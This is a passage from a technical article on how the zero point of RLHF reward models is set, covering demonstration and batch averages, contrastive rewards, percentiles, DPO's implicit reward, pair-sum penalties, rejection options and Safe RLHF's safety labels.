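| B1 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |
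| B2 | −2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Person's answer to A | 1.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Person's answer to B | −1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

After OpenAI's normalisation, an answer that scores zero has the same reward as human answers get on average across the dataset, but a rater would not necessarily be indifferent between it and a human answer to the same prompt. On the Reddit post about a man with feelings for a friend, the human summary scored −1.66 and the PPO-trained policy's summary scored 2.87. Treating 2.87 as the policy's lead over the human summary gives a predicted win rate of 95%, but the actual lead is 4.53, which gives 99%. The error is larger for the starting model's summary, which scored −3.42. Treating that score as the gap gives a 3% chance of beating the human summary, but the summary actually trails by 1.76, which gives 15%.

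Rafailov and colleagues write that earlier projects normalised the average reward to zero "for all x", but the average in their formula runs over prompts as well as responses. The phrase could easily mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI centred the rewards for each prompt separately.

Centring each prompt on its own demonstration would have required no new demonstrations for the Reddit data, because every post came with a summary by its author. InstructGPT would have needed many more, because Ouyang and colleagues had demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts but ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. One demonstration per prompt is also a noisy reference point, since some people write better answers than others.

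The standard set by demonstrations also varies between datasets. On Reddit posts, raters preferred a trained 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, so zero there is a standard that a small model could beat. On news articles, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that raters preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary. If a developer set zero by those references, copying the article's opening would often earn a positive score.

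Another problem with InstructGPT's zero is that the preference data contain only comparisons between model outputs, so no chain of comparisons links those outputs to the labellers' demonstrations. The reward of a demonstration relative to a model's answer therefore depends on how the reward model generalises. This was less of a problem in the summarisation project, where raters also compared the reference summaries with model outputs.

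### Averages over the starting model or the current batch

A year before the summarisation paper, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the starting model instead of demonstrations. They normalised the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over prompts from the dataset and the starting model's answers to them:

```
normalised reward = ( r(x, y) − m₀ ) / s₀

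m₀, s₀ = mean and standard deviation of r(x, y)
         over prompts x and starting-model answers y
```

Setting zero by the starting model's own answers requires no written demonstrations, but the developer has to generate and score a sample of answers. Zero is then the average reward of those answers across all prompts. As with demonstrations, the same mean is subtracted for every prompt, so each prompt's offset remains in the reward.

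Dividing by s₀ also changes the unit. With the spread of 1.91 that Huang and colleagues measured for their largest reward models, a normalised difference of 1 would be a raw difference of 1.91, which predicts 87% agreement among raters, compared with 73% for a raw difference of 1. With the spread of 1.36 for their middle-sized models, a normalised difference of 1 predicts 80%. Converting normalised scores back into preference probabilities therefore requires s₀.

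Some training code computes the statistics from the current batch instead, which costs almost nothing. If it subtracts the batch mean, zero means "as good as the current policy's average answer in this batch", and it moves with every batch. Huang and colleagues describe an optional variant, inherited from Ziegler and colleagues' code, that divides by the batch's standard deviation but then adds the mean back:

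```
whitened reward = ( r − mean ) / sd + mean
```

Whitening rewards while keeping their batch mean loses any zero that the developer set earlier. With a batch mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, a raw reward of 0 becomes 2, and only a raw reward of −4 becomes 0. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this whitening made the summaries shorter, and the judging model chose them less often.

Running averages over many batches are steadier, but they can drift during training. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the running standard deviation of the rewards kept rising. Dividing by it steadily shrank the rewards and slowed learning, and removing the division gave better results.

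### The average of stored answers to the same prompt

Shen and colleagues' own method does remove the per-prompt offsets. Before reinforcement learning begins, they sample k answers to each training prompt from the starting model, score them and store the average. During training they subtract this average from the reward of each new answer to the same prompt, and call the result a contrastive reward:

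```
contrastive reward = r(x, y) − (1/k) · Σ r(x, yⱼ)

where y₁, …, y_k are starting-model answers to x
```

This method takes k generations and k reward-model passes per prompt, which the developer can run once, before training. A score of zero means "as good as the starting model's average answer to this prompt". This is the natural zero for measuring improvement, but it doesn't show whether an answer is acceptable. If all the starting model's answers to a medical question are dangerous, one that is slightly less dangerous than average scores above zero.

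Shen and colleagues report that their policy beat one trained with ordinary PPO on dialogue, summarisation and safety data. On 100 helpfulness prompts, it won 58% of the comparisons and lost 35%, with people deciding the cases that GPT-4 did not settle. Its win rates were lower when judged by a separate reward model, UltraRM, at 54.4% on 500 dialogue prompts and 51.8% on 500 safety prompts.

Subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change the optimum of KL-regularised training, so any gain needs explaining. Shen and colleagues argue that the subtraction reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But their theorem concerns the average size of the contrastive reward on a prompt, and the subtraction doesn't change the differences between answers, which determine what the policy learns. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*,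 Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tested centring alone on a helpfulness task, and it performed the same as raw rewards. The gain in Shen and colleagues' experiments therefore probably came from less noisy updates or from a change they made to the scale.

That change deserves a warning. To bring contrastive rewards back to the size of the originals, Shen and colleagues multiply them by

```
λ = running mean of the raw reward / running mean of the contrastive reward
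```

The numerator depends on the raw zero point, so λ fails the shift test. If the raw rewards average 4 and the contrastive rewards 0.5, λ is 8. If the same reward model gave scores that were all 10 higher, λ would be 28, and a fixed KL penalty would be 3.5 times weaker relative to the reward. If the raw rewards averaged below zero, λ would be negative and training would favour the worse answers. When using contrastive rewards, it is better to leave λ out and set the scale directly.

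Several papers from 2026 instead take the average over a fresh group of answers, as group-based algorithms like RLOO and GRPO do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines reward centring as subtracting the current policy's expected reward for the prompt. A trainer estimates this from the few responses it is already generating, which adds almost no computation. A reward of zero then means that an answer is as good as the current policy's average answer to that prompt.

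A small group creates a bias, because each response contributes to the mean that gets subtracted from it. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) corrects this with a factor of G/(G − 1), where G is the size of the group. The factor comes from a simple identity:

```
r(x,yᵢ) − mean of all G  =  (G − 1)/G × [ r(x,yᵢ) − mean of the other G − 1 ]
```

In a group of B1, B2 and B3, the mean is 0 and B1 gets a centred score of 2. The other two average −1, so B1's lead over them is 3, which is its centred score multiplied by 3/2. This correction doesn't move the zero, but without it the same lead gives a smaller score in a small group than in a large one.

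The zero point also depends on which responses are included in the group. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gives correct solutions a bonus for resembling an expert's solution and centres the bonus over the correct solutions alone. Wrong solutions have no bonus, and counting them as zeros would lower the mean. If a group contains two correct solutions with bonuses of 0.6 and 0.4 and two wrong solutions, the mean over the correct ones is 0.5, so the centred bonuses are 0.1 and −0.1. Including the wrong ones would halve the mean to 0.25 and make both centred bonuses positive.

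*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) turns each reward into a z-score by subtracting the prompt's mean reward under the pretrained model and dividing by the prompt's standard deviation. Its prompts all ask for a polite but firm completion of "Thank you for your …, but…" and differ only in the missing phrase. Even so, the rewards from a public Skywork reward model were on a different scale for each phrase. This method requires extra sampling (50 completions for each of 410 training prompts), and the resulting scores no longer share a common unit across prompts. On a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1, two answers that are two z-units apart differ by only 0.2 in reward, and raters would barely distinguish them. On a prompt with a standard deviation of 2, they differ by 4, which predicts 98% agreement.

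### The choice of model behind the average

The reference answers do not have to come from the model under training. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) centred the rewards of existing responses on twelve separately generated answers per prompt, six from a small Qwen model and six from a small Llama model. They then kept the 30% of responses with the highest centred scores and looked up their helpfulness ratings from human raters, on a scale from 0 to 4. Using only the six Qwen answers lowered the average rating by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points, depending on the reward model. Using only the six Llama answers changed it by −0.04 to +0.04 points.

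These shifts are small compared with the effect of centring itself. Centring with all twelve references gave worse selections than raw scores for each of the six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The prompt means evidently contained some useful information as well as the arbitrary offsets.

The reference answers in this experiment were also two to three times longer than the responses being scored. Reward models often score longer answers higher. In the OpenAI summarisation project, when an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the edited version only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. Long reference answers can therefore set the zero too high for reasons unrelated to quality. Anyone reporting centred scores should also state which model wrote the reference answers, at what temperature, and how long they were.

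### How many samples a zero needs

A mean estimated from k independent samples has a standard error of s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, so an average over a few samples is uncertain. The table uses s = 1.5, which is in the range that Huang and colleagues measured across whole datasets, though the spread within one prompt is probably somewhat smaller. The last column gives the chance that an answer with a centred score of exactly 0 beats a truly average answer if the estimated mean is one standard error too low or too high.

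| Samples per prompt | Standard error | Chance of beating a truly average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 18% to 82% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 32% to 68% |
| 12 | 0.43 | 39% to 61% |
| 64 | 0.19 | 45% to 55% |

With four samples, the sign of a centred score of 0.5 is little more reliable than a guess. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples.

With stored samples, the error in the zero is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it acts as a per-prompt offset, though a much smaller one than the offset it replaces. It doesn't affect rankings within the prompt or the optimum of KL-regularised training, and a handful of samples is enough to reduce noise in training. Shen and colleagues tried one, three and five samples per prompt, and on the dialogue prompts UltraRM's win rate over PPO rose from 49.2% to 52.4% and then 54.4%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so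 this is at most weak evidence of a trend. A threshold needs far more samples, because any error in the zero changes which answers pass.

A developer with few samples can shrink each prompt's estimated mean towards the overall mean, in proportion to how noisy the estimate is. This reduces the error but leaves part of the offset in the reward. If the prompts' true means have a standard deviation of 2 and each estimate comes from four samples, the best linear estimate removes about 88% of a prompt's deviation from the overall mean. A prompt whose offset is 10 above that mean would keep about 1.2 of the difference.

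### A high percentile instead of the average

Wang and colleagues wanted zero to mark a good answer, because their method flattens the reward above it. By default, they set zero at the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards for the same prompt, so an answer at zero scores higher than 85% of the answers that model would give. They advise choosing a level that represents a good response, that the model can reach, and at which the reward model's predictions are still meaningful.

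They first sample 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and compute the mean and standard deviation of their rewards. They then train two further models to predict these two numbers from the prompt alone. Assuming that each prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution, any percentile follows from the predictions:

```
r_ref(x) = predicted mean(x) + s × predicted standard deviation(x)

s = 0 for the median, about 0.7 for the 75th percentile, about 1.04 for the 85th
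```

On prompt B the mean is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 1.4, which gives the 1.25 in the opening table.

Most of the computation comes at the start. Sampling 64 responses for each of 22,000 prompts, about half of Wang and colleagues' helpfulness data, would produce 1.4 million responses. After that, a new prompt needs only one pass through each of the two predictors, and the developer can switch from the 85th percentile to the median without sampling again. The predictors also average out some of the sampling noise because they learn from many similar prompts. On unusual prompts they may be wrong, and the score would not show the error.

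A high percentile is harder to estimate than a mean. For 64 samples of normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.19 for the mean, 0.23 for the 85th percentile from the formula above, and 0.29 for the 85th percentile read from the sorted rewards. The formula is more precise than sorting, but it is biased when the rewards aren't normal. On prompt B, the starting model gives B1 20% of the time, so the true 85th percentile is B1's reward of 2, and the formula's estimate is 0.75 too low. Similar errors would occur if the rewards formed two clusters, such as one for refusals and one for real answers.

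### The zero of DPO's implicit reward

DPO requires no separate reference answers, because its implicit reward, β·log(π/π₀), comes with a zero of its own. Computing the reward takes one pass each through the trained policy and the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues show that this convention picks exactly one member from each family of equivalent rewards, the one with

```
Σ over y of π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )  =  1
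```

Any other member becomes this one when we subtract β·log Z(x), so β·log Z(x) is the reference point. It is a kind of average of the starting model's rewards that gives extra weight to high ones, and β controls how much. On prompt B:

| β | Raw reward at the zero | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.10 | 2.10 | 0.10 | −1.90 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.71 | −0.29 | −2.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.78 | −1.22 | −3.22 |
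| 0.05 | 1.92 | 0.08 | −1.92 | −3.92 |

With a large β, the zero is close to the starting model's average reward of −0.2. With a small β, it approaches the reward of the best response. Huang and colleagues trained their DPO models with β = 0.05, and at that setting a perfectly trained policy would give a negative implicit reward to nearly every answer except the best. B2 changes sign between the first two rows, although raters' preferences are the same in both. A DPO score of zero therefore means that training has left the answer's probability unchanged, and a good answer can have a negative score if there were better ones.

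Rafailov and colleagues describe subtracting the reward of a human answer as a single-sample estimate of β·log Z(x). Replacing the average of exp(r/β) with its value for one response gives β·log exp(r/β), which is r. But the estimate assumes that the response came from the starting model, which a human answer didn't. Even for responses from the starting model, the estimate is too low on average. On prompt B with β = 2, the rewards of single responses average −0.2, while β·log Z is 0.29.

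*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) avoids estimating Z. It centres the external and implicit rewards by subtracting each one's weighted average over a group of samples, using the same weights for both, and trains the model to make the centred rewards agree. The unknown β·log Z cancels for any weights that add up to 1. The paper's weights depend on a temperature. At a high temperature, all samples count equally and zero is the group's average reward. At a low temperature, the best sample dominates and zero is the group's maximum.

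### A penalty on the sum of each pair's rewards

All these methods apply the reference point after the reward model has finished training. The penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues acts during training instead. Written as a loss to minimise, it is:

```
loss = −log σ( r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected) )  +  η · [ r(x,chosen) + r(x,rejected) ]²
```

where η is a small positive number. (In the paper, the penalty has a plus sign in an objective that training maximises. Taken literally, that would push the sums away from zero, so anyone implementing the formula from the paper should subtract the penalty.)

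Eisenstein and colleagues added it so that they could take the lowest or median score of an ensemble of reward models, which they hoped would stop a policy from exploiting one model's errors. Suppose that reward models P and Q disagree about B1 and B2:

| | B1 | B2 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | B1 |
| Q | 1 | 1.5 | B2 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | B1 |
| Minimum after adding 10 to P | 1 | 1.5 | B2 |
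| Minimum after centring each model on the pair's midpoint | −0.25 | −1 | B1 |

Once P's offset is large, the minimum on this prompt is Q's score, and P has no effect. With three or more models and widely spaced offsets, the median is likewise the score of whichever model has the middle offset. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation across models from the mean score, to lower the reward where models disagree. Without the penalty, that standard deviation would mostly measure differences between offsets.

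The penalty doesn't make the models rank answers the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers among 16 samples more than half the time. Offsets can't affect which answer scores highest, so the models differed in how they scored the answers relative to each other. Ensembles made training more robust, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs, but they didn't remove errors that all the members shared.

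The position of the zero follows from minimising the penalty over a constant C added to both rewards:

```
[ r(x,chosen) + C + r(x,rejected) + C ]²  =  0
when  C = −[ r(x,chosen) + r(x,rejected) ] / 2
```

This puts zero at the midpoint of the pair the raters compared. If they compared B1 with B2, the midpoint is 1 and B2 scores −1. If they compared B2 with B3, the midpoint is −1 and B2 scores 1. The two rewards in a pair are equal and opposite, so a score of 1 means a difference of 2, which is an 88% chance of beating the other answer in that pair. A prompt outside the training data has no compared pair, so the network extrapolates the zero from pairs on similar prompts.

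η determines how close the levels get to zero in one pass through the data. With η = 0.01, a pair whose midpoint is 5 has a penalty of 1, which is more than the preference loss of 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction. A pair whose midpoint is 0.5 has a penalty of only 0.01, so the penalty does little to remove the last half point.

Two open libraries offer this penalty with different defaults. Hugging Face's TRL leaves it off unless the user sets a coefficient, and the example in the *TRL documentation* uses 0.01. EasyDeL sets the coefficient to 0.1 by default. With default settings, the same preference data will therefore produce scores with an arbitrary zero point in TRL and scores with zero near the midpoint of each pair in EasyDeL. A user who downloads a reward model needs to know which setting its developer chose.

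TRL's coefficient and subtracting the current policy's mean set different zero points, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents the first as the implementation of the second. The coefficient's penalty fixes the zero while the reward model trains, using pairs that may come from other models and without sampling from the policy. If the preference pairs came from weak models and the policy is strong, nearly all the policy's answers will score above the penalty's zero, while about half would score above the policy's own mean.

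### When a reference point goes out of date

As a policy trains, its answers move away from those that defined its zero. On prompt B, KL-regularised training with β = 2 raises the average reward from −0.2 to 0.75. B2 is now 0.75 below the policy's average, although a zero from stored starting-model answers still gives it a score of 0.2. That score correctly places B2 above the starting model's average, but it does not mean B2 is better than what the policy now produces. Percentiles also become outdated. The 1.25 mark is less demanding after training, because the starting model reached it 20% of the time and the trained policy reaches it 47% of the time.

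Whether to update the reference point depends on its purpose. Someone tracking progress should keep the old one, since refreshing it would hide the improvement. Someone who wants low noise in training should use recent answers. Shen and colleagues suggest running a second round of training with the first round's policy as the source of the stored answers. If a developer does the equivalent with DPO and makes the trained policy the new starting model, every implicit reward returns to zero, and B1's 1.71 disappears from the score. With the same β in both rounds, the developer can recover the total by adding the implicit rewards of the two rounds:

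```
β·log( π₂/π₀ )  =  β·log( π₂/π₁ )  +  β·log( π₁/π₀ )
```

Retraining the reward model is more serious, because the new model has new offsets. Subtracting an old average from a new reward leaves the difference between the two models' offsets in every score:

```
[ r(x,y) + C_new(x) ] − [ m(x) + C_old(x) ]  =  r(x,y) − m(x) + [ C_new(x) − C_old(x) ]
```

Even the overall reward level can differ widely between models. Going by the variation between seeds in Huang and colleagues' 2.8-billion-parameter models, the mean rewards of two independently trained models would typically differ by about 3.4. Ziegler and colleagues had to deal with this in their experiments with continuing data collection, where they retrained the reward model 19 times in one run, each time with a newly randomised final layer. They normalised each version to keep the mean and scale constant across all 20, but the per-prompt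 offsets could still change with every retraining.

The repair takes little compute if the developer has kept the reference answers as well as their rewards. The new reward model can score the old answers, and the developer can recompute each mean or percentile without generating new text. Wang and colleagues' two predictors would need retraining on the new scores. A demonstration mean requires a new pass over the demonstrations when the reward model changes, and also when the prompts change, because a bias that makes Reddit summaries average zero may not do the same for summaries of news articles.

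## Setting zero by a human judgement of acceptability

When the reference point is another answer, or an average of other answers, a score of zero means "as good as those", and they may all be bad. To find out whether an answer is good enough, developers have to ask people. They can give raters an outside option, which lets them reject every response shown, or ask them to label each answer safe or unsafe, or to grade it. In each case the rater compares an answer with a standard instead of another answer. If the standard's reward is defined as zero, every answer linked to it has a definite reward, and adding an offset to those rewards would change the fit.

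### Letting raters reject every answer

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, adapt a model of choice from the economist Daniel McFadden. A rater sees J responses to a prompt and can also pick option 0, which rejects them all. Each option has a utility made up of a fixed part u and a random error:

```
U(x, yᵢ) = u(x, yᵢ) + εᵢ      for i = 0, 1, …, J
```

The rater picks the option with the highest utility. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of picking option i is:

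```
P(i) = exp( u(x, yᵢ) ) / Σ over j from 0 to J of exp( u(x, yⱼ) )
```

With two responses and no option to reject, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Now write T(x) for the utility of rejecting, which is the level that an answer to prompt x has to reach. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(T(x)) gives:

```
R(x, yᵢ)  = u(x, yᵢ) − T(x)

P(i)      = exp( R(x, yᵢ) ) / [ 1 + Σ over j from 1 to J of exp( R(x, yⱼ) ) ]
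P(reject) = 1 / [ 1 + Σ over j from 1 to J of exp( R(x, yⱼ) ) ]

so   R(x, yᵢ) = log P(i) − log P(reject)
```

R is a score centred on rejection. It equals the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting everything, which the raters' choices determine. Suppose the raters see B1 and B2, with raw rewards of 2 and 0, and the threshold T is −1, 1 or 3 on the same scale.

| Threshold | R for B1 | R for B2 | Choose B1 | Choose B2 | Reject both | B1's share when raters choose |
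|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 88% |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | 25.9% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 88% |

The last column is all that ordinary comparisons record, and it is the same in every row. The rejections distinguish the rows.

A reward of zero means that half of the raters would accept the answer if they saw it alone. The model assumes independent errors, which is a problem when raters see several similar answers. Someone who rejects an answer will probably reject a near-copy of it, but the formula gives each copy a fresh chance of acceptance. If raters accept a set of near-copies half the time regardless of its size, the fitted reward of each copy is 0 for one answer, −0.7 for two and −2.2 for nine. Rho and Lee consider the assumption a tolerable approximation. The assumption is safer when every rater sees the same number of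 responses and the responses differ from each other.

Training maximises the sum of these log-probabilities over all the recorded choices:

```
if the rater chose yᵢ:     R(x, yᵢ) − log( 1 + Σ exp( R(x, yⱼ) ) )
if the rater rejected all:          − log( 1 + Σ exp( R(x, yⱼ) ) )
```

The gradient for each response's reward is 1 minus its predicted probability if the rater chose it, and minus its predicted probability otherwise. In the middle row of the table, if the rater rejects both responses, B1 is pushed down by 0.665 and B2 by 0.090. If the rater chooses B1, it is pushed up by 0.335 and B2 is pushed down by 0.090, so the net push is upward. The two pushes don't cancel as they do in Bradley-Terry training, so even the bias of the reward head gets a gradient.

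Rejections may be rare, and a developer may be tempted to balance the data by repeating them. This moves the zero. If Q(i) is option i's share of the original choices and H(i) its share after resampling, the fitted reward becomes:

```
R′(x, yᵢ) = R(x, yᵢ) + log( H(i)/Q(i) ) − log( H(0)/Q(0) )
```

Suppose raters reject 10% of the time and the developer rebalances the training data to raise this share to 50%. Rejections are then 5 times as common as before and choices of any response 0.56 times as common, so every reward falls by 2.2. An answer with a true reward of 2, which 88% of raters would accept on its own, now scores −0.2. Accuracy on comparisons doesn't reveal the error. A developer who recorded the original shares can add the 2.2 back. Balancing the rejections separately for each prompt is worse because the shift differs between prompts.

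Rho and Lee, who use the zero to decide when to stop sampling, tested the model only with simulated raters. A sentiment classifier scored continuations of film reviews from −1 to 1, and the simulation gave rejection a score of 0 on every prompt before adding random errors. Rho and Lee expect real thresholds to be higher for factual questions than for creative ones, but they did not simulate this difference.

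Developers have collected data of this kind but have tended to discard them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless, then excluded those labels before training. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of over 40,000 pairs, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed any pair for which even one of the three to five annotators had picked that option. If each annotator had a 10% chance of rejecting a pair, this rule would remove it 27% of the time with three annotators and 41% with five. Pairs that divide the annotators this way are especially useful for locating the zero.

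### A safety label on each answer

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, kept the extra labels and trained on them. Their cost model is a reward model for harm, so a higher number is worse. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked answers to the same prompt by harmlessness, and separately by helpfulness. For one pair, the loss is:

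```
loss = − log σ( c(x, worse) − c(x, better) )
       − log σ( s(worse)  · c(x, worse) )
       − log σ( s(better) · c(x, better) )

where "worse" is the more harmful answer,
and s(y) = +1 if y has the label "unsafe", −1 if "safe"
```

The ranking term is the usual pairwise loss. The two label terms are ordinary logistic classification, and Dai and colleagues show that they are also Bradley-Terry comparisons with a virtual response y₀, which lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. The probability that y is more harmful than y₀ is σ(c(x, y) − 0), which is the label term for an unsafe answer. The label term for a safe answer is the probability that y₀ is more harmful than y, σ(0 − c(x, y)). Nobody has to write y₀, since the loss uses only its cost.

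Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and the other complies. Suppose the cost model scores the refusal −1 and the compliant answer 2.

| | Original costs | 10 added to both | 0.5 subtracted from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the refusal, labelled safe | −1 | 9 | −1.5 |
| Cost of the harmful answer, labelled unsafe | 2 | 12 | 1.5 |
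| Ranking loss | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Label loss, refusal | 0.31 | 9.00 | 0.20 |
| Label loss, harmful answer | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.49 | 9.05 | 0.45 |

Adding 10 to both rewards does not change the ranking loss, but it makes the total loss about 18 times larger. If the gap between the two rewards is fixed at 3, the best position for zero is halfway between them.

A penalty on the sum of each pair's rewards would also put zero at the midpoint here, but it would do the same for two safe answers, whereas the label terms push the costs of both below zero. If annotators always agree that the two answers are safe, no finite cost minimises the label terms, and the final costs depend partly on a small penalty on squared costs that Dai and colleagues added in later rounds. The sign of a cost is then informative, but its size is a poor measure of how far the answer is from being unsafe.

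### Can rankings overwhelm the labels?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that this loss can give a safe answer a positive cost. When annotators compare two harmless answers, the ranking term raises the cost of whichever is slightly less harmless. With k answers to a prompt there are k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so Pandit and colleagues expect the rankings to outweigh the labels as k grows.

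Their toy example has two safe answers. The safer one has a fixed cost c₁ of −0.9. The other has cost c₂, and the loss contains N comparisons between them and K labels:

```
loss(c₂) = − N · log σ(c₂ − c₁)  −  K · log σ(−c₂)
```

The best c₂ rises to 0.1, on the unsafe side, once N is about twice K. Five answers with ten comparisons reach that ratio.

The toy example's label count does not match Safe RLHF's loss, which includes both answers' labels in every pair. With k answers, that loss has k(k−1)/2 ranking terms and k(k−1) label terms, or two label terms per ranking term. Under this loss, each comparison in the toy example adds one label term for the second answer, so K equals N. The best c₂ is then c₁/2, or −0.45, however many comparisons there are.

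Fixing c₁ also creates a conflict that training can avoid. Costs of −10 and −5 satisfy the ranking and both safe labels. Even with two comparisons per label, these costs reduce the total loss, including the loss from the safer answer's label, from 1.71 at the toy example's solution to 0.02.

An appendix gives another example, in which a safe answer has a cost of −0.92 and an unsafe one 2.61. Pandit and colleagues report a loss of 12.2 for this correctly ordered pair and conclude that training could move the costs in the wrong direction. But they put the safe answer in the position that Safe RLHF uses for the more harmful answer. With the answers in the right positions, the loss is 0.44.

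A weaker version of the criticism holds. If the network cannot lower the cost of very safe answers much further, perhaps because of the penalty on large costs, the ranking term pulls the next-safest answers up towards zero. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, multiplies the label terms by an adjustable weight, so a developer can strengthen them.

The experiments in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* are harder to dismiss. Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings. They applied both cost models to 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF policy and asked human experts to check the answers that each model classed as safe.

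| Cost model | Answers classed as safe | Experts agreed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 | 90.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 91.5% |

Safe RLHF's cost model therefore put at least 628 safe answers above zero. A misplaced zero can't be the whole problem. If the model had ranked the answers well and merely been too strict, almost all of the 94 it accepted should have been safe, but its precision was about the same as its rival's. Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors to sensitivity to keywords. For example, the model gave a cost of 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

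On test data from Safe RLHF's own project, the cost models had classified 85% to 96% of answers correctly. Their zero evidently did not transfer to a different set of prompts. The pairwise loss was not necessarily responsible, because the two cost models also differed in their training data and labelling rules. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier as the only source of costs, it was much less effective at making their policy harmless.

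### Labels, grades and rubrics

Other kinds of absolute judgement fix the zero in different ways.

| Judgement | What fixes the zero | What can move it between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting all answers | Even odds of acceptance for one answer | How much raters expect on each prompt |
| Safe or unsafe label | Even odds of either label | How the guidelines apply to each topic |
| Grade from 0 to 4 | The wording of the lowest grade | How raters read the grades for easy and hard tasks |
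| Good, normal or bad label | The boundary that the developer chooses | What raters count as normal for each task |
| Judge model's score with a rubric | The judge's reading of the scale and criteria | How strict each prompt's rubric is |

A person can label a single answer as safe or unsafe without comparing it with another. The network learns σ(r) as the probability of one of these labels, so r = 0 means that the two are equally likely, provided that the training data contain them in the same proportions as the answers the model will judge in use. If a developer trains on data that are half unsafe and uses the model where 5% of answers are unsafe, the predicted log-odds of "unsafe" will be 2.9 too high.

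Grades contain more information than a yes-or-no label. For HelpSteer2, annotators graded each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and a regression model learned to predict the grade. A prediction of zero means the lowest grade, so a developer who wants zero to mean "acceptable" has to choose a grade and subtract it from the predictions. Grades are coarse, however, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* found that when two answers had the same grade, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

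Training on comparisons after grades can lose the zero point that the grades set. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was first trained by regression on grades and then with a Bradley-Terry loss. That loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the reward levels could drift away from the grades in the second stage. A developer would have to keep some grades in the loss to prevent this.

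A bounded scale doesn't fix the level by itself either. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to predict a probability for each of several ratings. The predicted preference is the probability that one answer's rating is higher than the other's. On a scale from 1 to 9, ratings of 5 and 4 give the same preference as 8 and 7. The paper therefore adds labels of good, normal or bad, which confine an answer's rating to part of the scale. Adding them lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 74.2% to 73.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model and raised it from 73.1% to 73.8% for the 72-billion one, so the labels did little or no harm to ranking ability in these tests.

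Developers increasingly ask language models to grade outputs. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models judging videos from 1 to 5 bunched their scores near the top, and that paraphrasing the instructions could shift the scores, so the scores are less absolute than they look. Tang and colleagues have the model first write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, from the prompt alone. In their tests, a rubric raised the standard deviation of one small judge model's scores from 0.258 to 0.471.

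The rubric makes the standard visible, but the standard differs for every prompt, so a 3 under a strict rubric may be a better video than a 4 under a lenient one. Training on human scores doesn't correct this, because RewardVerse's calibration loss compares the difference between the model's scores for two videos with the difference between their human scores, and any constant added to both videos' scores cancels out. Tang and colleagues chose to compare differences because fitting absolute scores can easily overfit with only 30 preference pairs for each aspect of quality.

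### Whose standard, and when

The outside option replaces an arbitrary offset with a threshold that raters apply. But the data determine only the difference R = u − T between an answer's quality u and the threshold T, and Rho and Lee don't estimate T separately. If a poem scores 1 and a medical answer −1, the poem may be better, or the raters may demand more of medical answers. The scores are enough to tell whether raters would accept each answer, but not to compare the answers' quality, because the unknown threshold shifts each score as the arbitrary offset did.

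Thresholds also differ between people. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that each rater's perception of harm rises with its true severity, along a curve that can differ between raters. Some raters use only the ends of a scale. The usual correction subtracts a constant from each rater's grades, and sometimes rescales them, but the paper cites evidence that real differences are often more complicated.

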